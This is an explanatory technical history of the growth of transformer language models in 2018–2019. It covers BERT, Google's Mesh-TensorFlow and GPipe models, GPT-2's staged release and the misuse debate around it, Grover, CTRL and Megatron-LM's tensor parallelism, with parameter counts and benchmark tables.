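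Tripling BERT's size also raised its average score on the GLUE benchmark, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 79.6 to 82.1. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, which has 2,500 training examples. GPT-1 had scored 56.0%, less than an earlier system without its kind of pretraining. The larger BERT's fine-tuning was sometimes unstable on such small datasets, so the researchers ran it several times and submitted the version that did best on validation data, which may have raised its scores a little.

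BERT beat GPT-1 mainly for reasons other than size. The smaller BERT had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but scored 4.5 points higher on the GLUE average, and the larger BERT added another 2.5 points. BERT also trained on four times as much text. But when Devlin and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on the same text to predict from left to right, without the passage-matching task, its MRPC accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.5%. BERT could also have performed better at the same size. *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) notes that RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT, gained from longer training, bigger batches and more data.

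### Larger models than BERT

The largest transformer that Devlin and colleagues had found in the literature was the 235-million-parameter character model, but they had missed at least two larger ones. One was a 375-million-parameter translation model, also from Google, that Chen and colleagues reported in April 2018. Its d_ff is 8,192, twice the usual size, which brings its layers to 277 million parameters. The remaining 98 million match the size of three separate vocabulary tables of 32,000 entries each, where the original transformer had one. The extra tables also explain why Chen and colleagues count 93 million parameters in the base model and Vaswani and colleagues count 65 million.

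In September 2018, *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018), from Facebook, reported a decoder language model with 465 million parameters. It reached a perplexity of 24.1 on the One Billion Word benchmark, compared with 30.0 for the best single LSTM of 2016, which had over a billion parameters. The model kept whole words but used shorter vectors for rarer ones: 1,024 numbers for each of the 60,000 most common words, 256 for the next 100,000 and 64 for the remaining 640,000. This reduced the embedding table from roughly 800 million parameters to 128 million, leaving more of the model's total parameters for its layers.

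Baevski and Auli also trained a 533-million-parameter version for comparison, with word tables that used more parameters. Its perplexity was worse, at 27.2, but it was the largest dense transformer language model by total parameters when BERT appeared.

| Reported | Model | Total parameters | In the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Original transformer, big | 213 million | 176 million |
| April 2018 | Chen and colleagues' translation model | 375 million | 277 million |
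| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million | 85 million |
| August 2018 | 64-layer character model | 235 million | 201 million |
| September 2018 | Baevski and Auli's best model | 465 million | 336 million |
| September 2018 | Baevski and Auli's comparison model | 533 million | 201 million |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 340 million | 302 million |

BERT is not the largest model even without counting word embeddings, because Baevski and Auli's best model has about 11% more parameters in its layers.

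Memory was not yet a barrier to models of this size. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the larger BERT takes about 5.4 GB before activations. That is a third of the memory of a 16 GB processor, though a model ten times larger would not have fit.

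## Google's models of five and six billion parameters, November 2018 to July 2019

A month after BERT, researchers at Google reported a dense transformer language model with 4.9 billion parameters, 14 times as many as the larger BERT. In 2019 another Google team, with two of the same members, trained a translation model with 6 billion parameters. Neither model appears in the lists of earlier record sizes in Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper.

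Both models were too large for one processor, so each team wrote software to divide a model among many processors. The two teams used different methods, and each method suited a different shape of network.

### The limits of data parallelism

In data parallelism, every processor has a full copy of the model. At each step, it

1. takes its own share of the batch, the set of texts for that step,
2. computes gradients from that share with its own copy of the model,
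3. adds its gradients to those of all the other processors, an operation known as all-reduce, and
4. applies the total to its copy.

The copies start out identical and make the same updates, so they stay identical.

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 4.9 billion parameters takes 78 GB of memory, not counting activations. Each core of Google's TPUv2, which the first team used, had only 8 GB, and adding cores would not have helped if each still had to hold a full copy of the model. Splitting a batch among more processors also increases the share of time spent on communication, because every processor has to exchange one gradient per parameter at each step, however few texts it handles.

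Model parallelism divides a model among processors. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that all the processors work on the same layer at once. Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a different group of layers, and each processor passes its output to the next.

### Mesh-TensorFlow's named dimensions

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) generalized data parallelism, which splits arrays along their batch dimension and copies arrays that lack one to every processor. Mesh-TensorFlow can split arrays along any dimension. The programmer names each array's dimensions, arranges the processors in a grid, or mesh, and chooses which named dimensions to split along which side of the grid. The software then adds the necessary communication between processors. The choice of split affects speed and memory use but not the results, apart from rounding.

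The paper's two-layer example is the transformer's feed-forward block in different notation. A matrix w turns d_io numbers into d_h hidden numbers, and a matrix v turns those back into d_io numbers. In the transformer, d_io is the width and d_h is d_ff.

Splitting the batch dimension over all the processors gives ordinary data parallelism. Splitting the hidden dimension gives each processor some columns of w and the matching rows of v. Each hidden number depends on a single column of w, so each processor can compute its share independently. It then multiplies its share by its rows of v to get a partial result for every output, and an all-reduce adds up the partial results. A two-dimensional grid of processors can do both, with the batch split across the grid's rows and the hidden dimension across its columns.

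Shazeer and colleagues give formulas for the resources each layout requires. The table below lists the values these formulas give for one feed-forward block of the 4.9-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 512 cores in batches of 65,536 tokens.

| Layout | Weights on each core | Numbers each core exchanges per step |
|---|---|---|
| Batch split 512 ways | 537 million | 537 million |
| Hidden dimension split 512 ways | 1 million | 134 million |
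| Batch split 16 ways, hidden dimension 32 ways | 17 million | 25 million |

For the full transformer, the team used the last layout, splitting the vocabulary, the feed-forward dimension and the attention heads along the same side of the grid. This works because every expensive operation involves exactly one of these dimensions, and no array contains two of them. Each core held 8 of the 256 heads and 8,192 of the 262,144 feed-forward units in every layer, for a total of about 153 million parameters.

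The method also explains the model's unusual shape. When processors split a hidden dimension, the ratio of communication to computation grows with the number of processors divided by d_h. To use more processors efficiently, the team had to widen the layers. Adding layers would not have helped, so they varied only d_ff and the number of heads. The largest models ran at 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, just over half the hardware's maximum.

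### The 4.9-billion-parameter language model

Shazeer and colleagues trained decoder-only language models of seven sizes on the One Billion Word benchmark and on more than 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. All the models have a width of 1,024 and heads of size 256. Perplexity is per word on the benchmark and per word piece on Wikipedia, so the two columns are not comparable.

| d_ff | Heads | Parameters | One Billion Word | Wikipedia |
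|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.14 billion | 35.0 | 8.74 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.22 billion | 31.7 | 8.03 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.37 billion | 28.9 | 7.44 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.67 billion | 26.8 | 6.99 |
| 65,536 | 64 | 1.28 billion | 25.1 | 6.55 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 2.48 billion | 24.1 | 6.24 |
| 262,144 | 256 | 4.90 billion | 24.0 | 6.01 |

The paper does not give the number of layers, but it can be calculated from the parameter counts. The vocabulary tables are the same size in every model, so the difference of 2.42 billion parameters between the two largest models must come entirely from the layers. Doubling the number of heads and d_ff adds 0.403 billion weights to each layer, 134 million in attention and 268 million in the feed-forward network. Dividing 2.42 by 0.403 gives six layers, the same number as in the original transformer's decoder.

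| Part of the largest model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6 × 4 × 1,024 × (256 × 256) | 1.61 billion |
| Feed-forward | 6 × 2 × 1,024 × 262,144 | 3.22 billion |
| Two vocabulary tables | 2 × 33,000 × 1,024 | 0.07 billion |
| Total | | 4.90 billion |

The vocabulary size of 33,000 is a guess chosen to fit the remainder, but the calculation then reproduces all seven published sizes. The Wikipedia models may each have had about 0.2 billion more parameters than listed, because the dataset's name suggests a vocabulary of about 128,000. Each layer of the largest model has 805 million weights, more than half as many as all of GPT-2.

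On Wikipedia, perplexity fell by 4.7% when the model grew from 1.28 to 2.48 billion parameters, and by another 3.7% when it grew to 4.90 billion. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the same two increases in size lowered it by 4.0% and then by only 0.4%.

The largest model was probably too large for the benchmark, which has about 0.8 billion words of training text, or one word for every six parameters. Training went through that text ten times. Shazeer and colleagues found that multiplying the model's scores for candidate words by 0.9 before converting them to probabilities lowered its perplexity from 24.0 to 23.5. This change makes every prediction less confident, so the improvement shows that the model had been overconfident. The researchers thought the likely cause was overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text. They report the correction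 only for the largest model, which leaves its advantage over the 2.48-billion-parameter one unclear. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, published the code with setup instructions that label the 5-billion-parameter version "too big for this dataset".

The corrected score was the best published result on the benchmark, slightly better than the 23.7 scored by a 2016 ensemble with more than 100 billion parameters. A Facebook transformer with 465 million parameters had scored 24.1 two months earlier. Google's model was more than ten times as large and did only slightly better, though the comparison is approximate because Google measured its score on development data.

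Translation quality similarly depended on the amount of training data. Shazeer and colleagues trained encoder-decoder models with up to 2.89 billion parameters, and the English-to-French score rose from 41.8 BLEU for the smallest model to 43.9 for the largest. For English-to-German, which has much less training data, the score peaked at 27.5 and fell to 26.7 for the largest model.

Training the largest language model on the benchmark took 13 hours, or about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations at 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.4 × 10²⁰ for ten passes through 0.8 billion words, though the number of tokens was somewhat higher because the model split some words into pieces. This was a very short training run for a model of its size. Shoeybi and colleagues used 1.2 × 10²² operations for Megatron-LM in 2019, about 40 times as many for a model only 1.7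 times as large.

### GPipe's micro-batches

The first version of the GPipe paper also dates from November 2018, and the 2019 versions added the six-billion-parameter translation model. Huang and colleagues used pipeline parallelism, which in its simplest form leaves most of the hardware idle. Suppose eight processors each hold an eighth of the layers. Each must wait for the previous one's output, so if the batch goes through as a single piece, only one processor works at a time.

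GPipe cuts the batch into smaller micro-batches. The first processor passes on its results for one micro-batch and starts on the next while the second processor works on the first. With K processors and M micro-batches, a pass through the model takes M + K − 1 steps, and each processor works during M of them. The idle share is therefore

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

For eight processors, this comes to 88% with one micro-batch, 64% with four and 18% with 32. In a test on a 48-layer transformer, eight processors ran almost five times as fast with 32 micro-batches as with one. Huang and colleagues found the lost time negligible with at least four micro-batches per processor, partly because processors can do some of their recomputation while they wait.

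The processors add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update the weights once, at the end of the batch. Training therefore follows the same steps no matter how many processors share the model. Some earlier pipelines updated the weights while other texts were still passing through, so they had to either compute gradients from outdated weights or store several versions of the model.

Each processor saves memory by storing only the activations that enter its group of layers during the forward pass and recomputing the others when it needs them for the gradients. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces activation memory from N × L to N + (L/K) × (N/M), where N is the number of texts in a batch, L is the number of layers, K is the number of processors and M is the number of micro-batches. With 128 texts, 48 layers, eight processors and 32 micro-batches, the figure drops from 6,144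 to 152.

Pipelines also need little communication, because processors exchange data only at the boundaries between groups of layers. Even without fast links between processors, training a 24-layer transformer was 3.3 times as fast on eight processors as on two. Tensor parallelism needs fast links because processors must combine partial results within every layer.

GPipe works only if each layer fits on one processor. It needed 12 bytes per parameter, so a single layer of Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model would have taken 9.7 GB, more memory than a TPUv2 core had. GPipe therefore suits networks with many moderately sized layers, while Mesh-TensorFlow suits those with a few very wide ones.

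To find the largest model that would fit, Huang and colleagues kept the width at 2,048 and added layers until they filled the 16 GB of memory on each TPUv3 core.

| Cores | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without GPipe | 3 | 0.28 billion |
| 1, with GPipe | 13 | 0.79 billion |
| 8 | 103 | 5.3 billion |
| 32 | 415 | 21.0 billion |
| 128 | 1,663 | 83.9 billion |

The largest version used about 13.5 GB on each core, with 7.3 GB for the parameters and the optimizer and the rest for activations. This was only a memory test, and a transformer with 1,663 layers might have been very hard to train, given the trouble the team had training one with 128.

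### The six-billion-parameter translation model

Huang and colleagues trained a model with 64 encoder layers and 64 decoder layers, divided among 16 processors, to translate from 102 languages into English. The training set had 25 billion examples, with between about ten thousand and a billion for each language. If the model's 32 attention heads have the usual size of 64, each layer has 42 to 50 million weights, and all the layers together have 5.9 billion.

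The team compared five multilingual models, in four sizes, with separate 350-million-parameter models for each language pair. Going from 400 million to 1.3 billion parameters improved translation substantially for all languages. Going to 3 billion and then 6 billion helped further, mostly for languages with plenty of data, but with diminishing returns. The largest model beat the separate models on every language pair, including those with little data, so what it learned from common languages evidently helped with rare ones.

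The team also compared two 1.3-billion-parameter models of different depths, one with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers and the other with 12 of each but wider layers. They did about equally well on languages with plenty of data, and the deeper model did much better on the others. But deep models were also harder to train. After a few thousand steps, their predictions often became extremely confident, and noisy examples then produced gradients large enough to destroy what the model had learned. The researchers fixed this by giving the feed-forward layers smaller initial weights and capping the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

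Increasing the batch size from 260,000 tokens to 4 million also improved the German-to-English score, from 30.9 to 32.7 BLEU. Such gains make it harder to tell how much of a model's quality comes from its size.

Despite the diminishing returns, larger models could still be useful for translation. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) tested dense models from 418 million to 12 billion parameters and concluded that even the largest might be underfitting, or too small to learn all it could from its data. The dataset covers translation between many pairs of languages, not only into English, so a large model may have more to learn from it.

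### Why the usual list leaves them out

Brown and colleagues do not explain how they chose the models for their lists, which also omit the 2018 transformers with 375 million and 533 million parameters. They may have named the models most readers knew. The models they included help test some more specific explanations.

The lists include both Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, although Nvidia released the weights of only a smaller version of Megatron-LM and Microsoft did not release Turing-NLG. Google's failure to release its trained models therefore does not explain why the lists omit them. GPipe's focus on translation doesn't explain much either, because one of the two lists starts with the original transformer, which was also a translation model, and the same passage mentions a sparse translation model with 50 billion parameters.

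A better explanation is that both papers present software. Shazeer and colleagues introduce a programming language, and Huang and colleagues introduce a library. Their large models are demonstrations and have no names. Shoeybi and colleagues read the papers this way, citing both as frameworks for model parallelism. They compare the size of their own 8.3-billion-parameter model only with BERT, at 24 times, and GPT-2, at 5.6 times. They leave out GPipe's translation model, although theirs was just 1.4 times as large. But their Megatron-LM was also mainly a method for splitting up models, and it appeared on the lists, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

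The main difference is probably how the researchers used their models. Brown and colleagues listed record sizes to argue that each increase had improved generated text or performance on other tasks. Google's two teams had little such evidence. They trained each model for a particular benchmark or for translation, tested it on the same kind of text, and did not adapt it to anything else. Megatron-LM's main results also came from only two language benchmarks, but its researchers had first trained it on 174 GB of general text.

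The 4.9-billion-parameter design was close to being a general language model. Its Wikipedia training set was about the same size as BERT's training text. Shazeer and colleagues had several of their benchmark models continue sentences that began "According to Ray Kurzweil", and noted that the larger models' continuations showed more knowledge of the world. They put the samples in an appendix and did not measure that knowledge.

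The 4.9-billion-parameter model qualifies for the record because it was dense, predicted ordinary text and completed its training. It was the largest known dense transformer language model from November 2018 until Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model in August 2019. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was less than a third of its size.

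## GPT-2 and the 1.5-billion models of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. With 1.56 billion parameters, it was about 13 times the size of GPT-1. OpenAI tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and withheld the full version for nine months over concerns about misuse. Two other groups trained models of almost the same size that year.

### Learning tasks from ordinary text

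GPT-1 needed fine-tuning on labeled examples for each task, and Radford and colleagues wanted to remove this step. They suspected that existing systems were brittle because each learned a single task from a single kind of text. Training on many tasks at once might help, but they expected a system to need hundreds or thousands of tasks to generalize well. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 tasks, and people had to build every dataset by hand.

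Ordinary text offered a way around this. A translation exercise can be written as one string containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation. A model trained to translate learns to predict the translation from the rest of the string, while a language model learns to predict the whole string. A perfect language model would therefore predict the translation perfectly too. Real models might never get close. In small preliminary experiments, large language models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training.

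Web pages contain incidental examples of tasks such as translation. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes someone who hates the word "perfume" and thinks the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Radford and colleagues speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn to perform the tasks it saw in text, because doing so would improve its predictions. This called for more varied text that would include many tasks, and a larger model to learn them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

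Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and now heads Anthropic, attributes much of the model's success to its training data. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and did not generalize well beyond it. That changed only when OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. In 2019, Amodei still thought scaling had only about a 50% chance of working out.

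### WebText and the four models

Radford and colleagues built a dataset called WebText from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net approval. They avoided Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because much of its text was unintelligible. The 45 million links yielded a little over 8 million documents after cleaning, or 40 GB of text. WebText excluded Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, and any link posted after December 2017.

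The team trained four models on this text. The smallest matches GPT-1 in depth and width, and the second smallest matches the larger BERT model. All four have a context of 1,024 tokens, twice as long as GPT-1's. The table uses OpenAI's corrected parameter counts, and its last two columns give accuracy on tests of predicting a missing word.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity | LAMBADA | Children's Book Test, nouns |
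|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | 37.5 | 75.2 | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 22.1 | 44.6 | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 17.5 | 42.2 | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best earlier result | | | 18.3 | 21.8 | 59.2% | 85.7% |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2's score depends partly on a filter that rules out very common words, which are rarely the right answer. Without the filter, the largest model scores 52.7%.

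GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word benchmark, whose shuffled sentences provide no long context. Some of these records did not require a large model, since the smallest already beat the best earlier perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText-2 and the best earlier accuracy on the Children's Book Test. The 774-million-parameter model beat the earlier best results on six of the seven datasets, and only WikiText-103 required the largest model.

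Radford and colleagues concluded that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion", meaning that each doubling in size improves performance by about the same amount. This is only roughly true. On LAMBADA, a doubling added 6.3 points of accuracy between the two smallest models, 4.1 between the middle two and 3.1 between the two largest. On WikiText-103, a doubling reduced perplexity by 21%, 15% and 21% over the same steps, with no clear slowdown.

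### Tasks without training

The researchers tested the model on other tasks by giving it text that suggested each task and letting it continue. The results ranged from competitive to very poor.

- **Reading comprehension.** After reading a document and a conversation about it, GPT-2 answered further questions with a score of 55 on a scale where people reach 89. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it often used simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.
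- **Summarization.** The researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The resulting summaries scored 21.4, barely more than three sentences picked at random (21.0). Without the hint the score fell to 15.0, so the model had at least recognized the task.
- **Translation.** From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU, against 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples. The surprise was that it could translate at all, because the team had removed non-English pages and only about 10 MB of French remained.
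- **Factual questions.** The largest model answered 4.1% correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest, which did no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question. Systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%.

Some of the test material could have been in WebText. The researchers searched for eight-word sequences shared with WebText, which made up about 3% of the test sets on average. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

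These scores showed that GPT-2 was a weak product, but they also gave OpenAI a reason to build a larger model. On factual questions and translation, models beat trivial methods only once they were large enough, so a still larger one might become useful.

Radford and colleagues also took the training results as a sign that even the largest GPT-2 underfitted WebText. An overfitted model predicts its training text much better than new text, but GPT-2's perplexity was similar on both and improved on both as the models grew. WebText has about 26 bytes of text, or four or five words, per parameter of the largest GPT-2. Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model, which had probably overfitted, had a sixth of a word of training text per parameter.

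The model was underfit, and making it larger was only one way to improve it. Its perplexity on new text was still falling when training stopped, so longer training would also have improved it.

### A release in four sizes

OpenAI published only the smallest GPT-2 model in February 2019. It listed possible misuses of the full model, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but expected that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss the consequences.

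In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model and gave the two larger ones to selected partners. It released the 774-million-parameter model in August and the full model on November 5. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that this staged release caused debate but that some people still recommend the approach.

The four models had the same design and training data, so people used their parameter counts to indicate how capable and how dangerous they were. In May, OpenAI judged that the second model carried a higher risk of misuse than the first but a much lower risk than the largest. MIT Technology Review described the early releases as 8% and roughly a quarter of the full model's size. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and called that version equivalent in size to the GPT-2 and Grover models already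 available.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University tested whether larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more persuasive text. People rated the credibility of text from the second-smallest model at 6.07 out of 10, the second-largest at 6.72 and the largest at 6.91. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI cited as a reason for releasing the largest model.

### Was withholding it justified?

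Some evidence supported the misuse argument. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the best GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

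Critics objected that delaying GPT-2's release would work only if the model was hard to copy. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described a replication at Brown University, and they published its weights before OpenAI released the original.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, argued that if developers kept their generators private, people would have little protection against attackers who built their own. Their model, Grover, writes news articles from a headline and other details. Raters gave propaganda a trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3 in its original form and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other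 detectors.

Model size also affected detection. The largest Grover correctly classified 99.8% of articles in a test that mixed human articles with the smallest Grover's, while the smallest classified 71.3% correctly when the largest generated the fakes. These results support both OpenAI's view that larger models pose more risk and the critics' view that defenders need access to them.

In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This does not settle the dispute, because the full model had not been public and the delay might have prevented some harm. But motivated groups could already train equivalent models, so the delay probably gave the public a few months to prepare without keeping the technology from those groups.

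### Grover and CTRL

Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence introduced Grover in May 2019. It uses GPT-2's architecture and comes in three sizes: 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 120 GB of news. Training the largest version took two weeks on 256 TPUv3 cores and cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000.

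That run processed 800,000 batches of 512 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or 419 billion tokens. By the usual rule, it needed about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, about 14 times as many as Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model used on its benchmark. Grover also shows that parameter count is an imperfect measure of ability. On news articles, Grover's two smaller versions had perplexities more than five points lower than the GPT-2 models of the same size, possibly because WebText also contained other kinds of writing.

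In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code such as "Reviews" or "Horror" at the start of each training text, so that users could later prompt the model with a code to get text in that style. They trained it on 140 GB of text for about two weeks on 256 TPUv3 cores. Salesforce released the full model immediately, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

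CTRL is larger than GPT-2 only because of its vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, five times GPT-2's. At a width of 1,280, its embedding table has about 320 million parameters. Its 48 layers have 1.32 billion parameters, fewer than the 1.47 billion in GPT-2's layers.

### Why 1.5 billion?

One explanation for the similar sizes is that a single processor could train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters. With Adam, the limit was 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB processor, and a TPUv3 core had only 16 GB. With 32-bit numbers, a model of GPT-2's size needs 18.7 GB for its weights and Adam's two running averages, before counting gradients and activations.

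Zellers and colleagues ran into this limit with Grover. They wrote that Adam's memory use made training their largest model "all but impossible", so they used Adafactor. For a matrix with a rows and b columns, Adafactor replaces one of Adam's averages, which has a × b entries, with two lists of lengths a and b. For one of GPT-2's 1,600-by-6,400 feed-forward matrices, the two lists would hold 8,000 numbers in place of 10.2 million.

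Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL with Adagrad, which keeps one running total per parameter, after finding that it used much less memory than Adam and trained smaller models about as fast. They also limited CTRL's training texts to 256 or 512 tokens, partly because they lacked memory. CTRL is better evidence than Grover that memory limited model size, because Grover's developers deliberately matched GPT-2's sizes and would probably have chosen 1.5 billion parameters anyway.

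The case is weaker for GPT-2 itself. Radford and colleagues do not name their hardware, but they thank a group of Google engineers for help with training infrastructure, which suggests TPUs. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another replication, which used Adafactor. Its programmer could not work out how OpenAI had fitted the model on a TPUv3 with Adam. OpenAI may have split the model among several cores. The engineers it thanks include Noam Shazeer and Youlong Cheng, who had worked on Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model and knew how to split a model this way.

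GPT-2's size may simply have been the next step in a series. The four models have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and Radford and colleagues say they spaced the model sizes roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The largest is a little over ten times the size of GPT-1. Neither their paper nor Amodei's 2026 account explains why OpenAI stopped there.

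## Megatron-LM and T5, August to October 2019

In the second half of 2019, Nvidia and Google each trained a larger dense transformer than anyone had before. Nvidia wanted to show that the processors it sells, which many AI researchers use, could train a very large language model. It announced Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters, in August. Google's researchers compared training methods, then built T5, with 11 billion parameters, to see how far the best methods would go. They reported it in October.

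In the same months, other researchers beat BERT with models that had about as many parameters or fewer. Their results made it unclear how much of the recent progress had come from size.

### Nvidia's engineering project

Nvidia described Project Megatron as "an effort to create the largest Transformer models". The company announced the 8.3-billion-parameter model alongside speed records for training and running BERT. AIwire (2019) reported that the smaller BERT completed a question-answering test in 2.2 milliseconds on Nvidia's T4 processors, compared with more than 40 milliseconds on conventional processors.

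Mesh-TensorFlow and GPipe could already split a large model, but Shoeybi and colleagues objected that both required rewriting the model and relied on custom software that was still under development. Their method adds a few communication steps to an existing model in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Other companies could adopt it easily, and Nvidia said in a 2020 presentation that Microsoft had used it to train Turing-NLG.

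### How Megatron-LM splits a layer

Megatron-LM has GPT-2's design, with 72 layers and a width of 3,072. It uses tensor parallelism. Let X be the input to a feed-forward block, with one row per token. The block computes

Y = g(XA), then Z = YB,

where A is the matrix that lengthens each token's list, B is the matrix that shortens it again, and g is the function applied in between. In GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, g is GeLU, a smoothed version of setting negative numbers to zero. With two processors, the calculation goes as follows:

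1. Both processors start with a full copy of X.
2. Each holds half the columns of A. The first computes Y₁ = g(XA₁) and the second Y₂ = g(XA₂), which are the left and right halves of Y.
3. Each holds the matching half of the rows of B and multiplies its own half of Y by them, giving Y₁B₁ and Y₂B₂.
4. An all-reduce adds the two products and gives both processors the sum, which is Z.

Mesh-TensorFlow makes the same split when it divides the hidden dimension. Cutting A by columns avoids an extra exchange between processors in the middle of the block. If each processor held half the rows of A instead, it would compute only part of every entry in XA, and the processors would have to add these parts before applying the function g. Applying g first would give the wrong answer. For example, 3 and −2 add up to 1, but setting negatives to zero before adding gives 3.

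Attention is even easier to split, because the heads do not depend on each other. The trained model has 24 heads of size 128, and each of eight processors takes three. A processor holds the columns of the query, key and value matrices that belong to its heads, and computes attention only for them. It then multiplies the result by the matching rows of the matrix that merges the heads, and an all-reduce adds up the eight products.

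Each layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, one for attention and one for the feed-forward block, and two more in the backward pass. The backward ones are needed because each processor used all of X but only some of the weights, so it can compute only part of the gradient for X, and the processors have to add the parts. With 72 layers, a training step takes 288 all-reduces, not counting any repeated when the model recomputes activations.

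Each group of eight processors handled eight texts of 1,024 tokens per step, so one exchange covered 8 × 1,024 × 3,072 numbers, or about 25 million. These took up 50 MB in 16-bit format. The researchers kept each group inside one server, where the links between processors carried 300 GB a second, compared with 100 GB a second between servers.

Shoeybi and colleagues split the vocabulary table separately, giving each processor 6,400 of its 51,200 entries and having it score only those as candidates for the next token. Collecting all the scores in one place would have meant exchanging 419 million numbers per step. Instead, each processor did its share of the error calculation first, which reduced the exchange to roughly one number per token, or about 8,000. Every processor repeated small operations such as normalization, since that took less time than sending the results between processors.

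### Speed on 512 processors

The full system had 512 V100 processors in 32 servers. Each group of eight processors held one copy of the model, and the 64 groups processed different texts in parallel, a method called data parallelism. Each processor held about a billion parameters, just under the 1.2 billion that the team could train on one V100.

That 1.2-billion-parameter model was also the baseline for speed, running at 39 trillion operations a second on one processor. The 8.3-billion-parameter model reached 15.1 petaFLOP/s (15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) on 512 processors. Its scaling efficiency was 76%, meaning it ran at 76% of the combined speed of 512 independent copies of the baseline. A version with 32 smaller attention heads instead of 24 had an efficiency of 74%.

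The baseline used only 30% of the processor's theoretical maximum, so the full system ran at about 23%. Google's 4.9-billion-parameter model had run at just over half of its hardware's maximum, though the two kinds of hardware are hard to compare. Tensor parallelism made larger models possible, but it was a poor way to speed up a model that already fitted on one processor. Spreading the 1.2-billion-parameter model over eight processors, without enlarging the batch, made training only three times as fast.

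Training took 9.2 days and covered 157 billion tokens, a little over four passes through the dataset. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, while Shoeybi and colleagues report 1.2 × 10²². Most of the difference comes from recomputing activations, which adds about a third to the estimate.

### Megatron-LM's results

Shoeybi and colleagues trained models of three sizes for the same number of steps on the same 174 GB of text, which combined Wikipedia, news, stories and pages linked from Reddit. They tested the models without fine-tuning.

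| Parameters | Layers | Width | Processors | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 64 | 19.31 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 54 | 1,920 | 128 | 12.76 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 72 | 3,072 | 512 | 10.81 | 66.5% |
| Best earlier result | | | | 16.43 | 63.2% |

Each doubling in model size lowered perplexity by about 14% between the two smaller models and about 9% between the two larger ones. The largest model's perplexity on held-out text was still falling when training ended.

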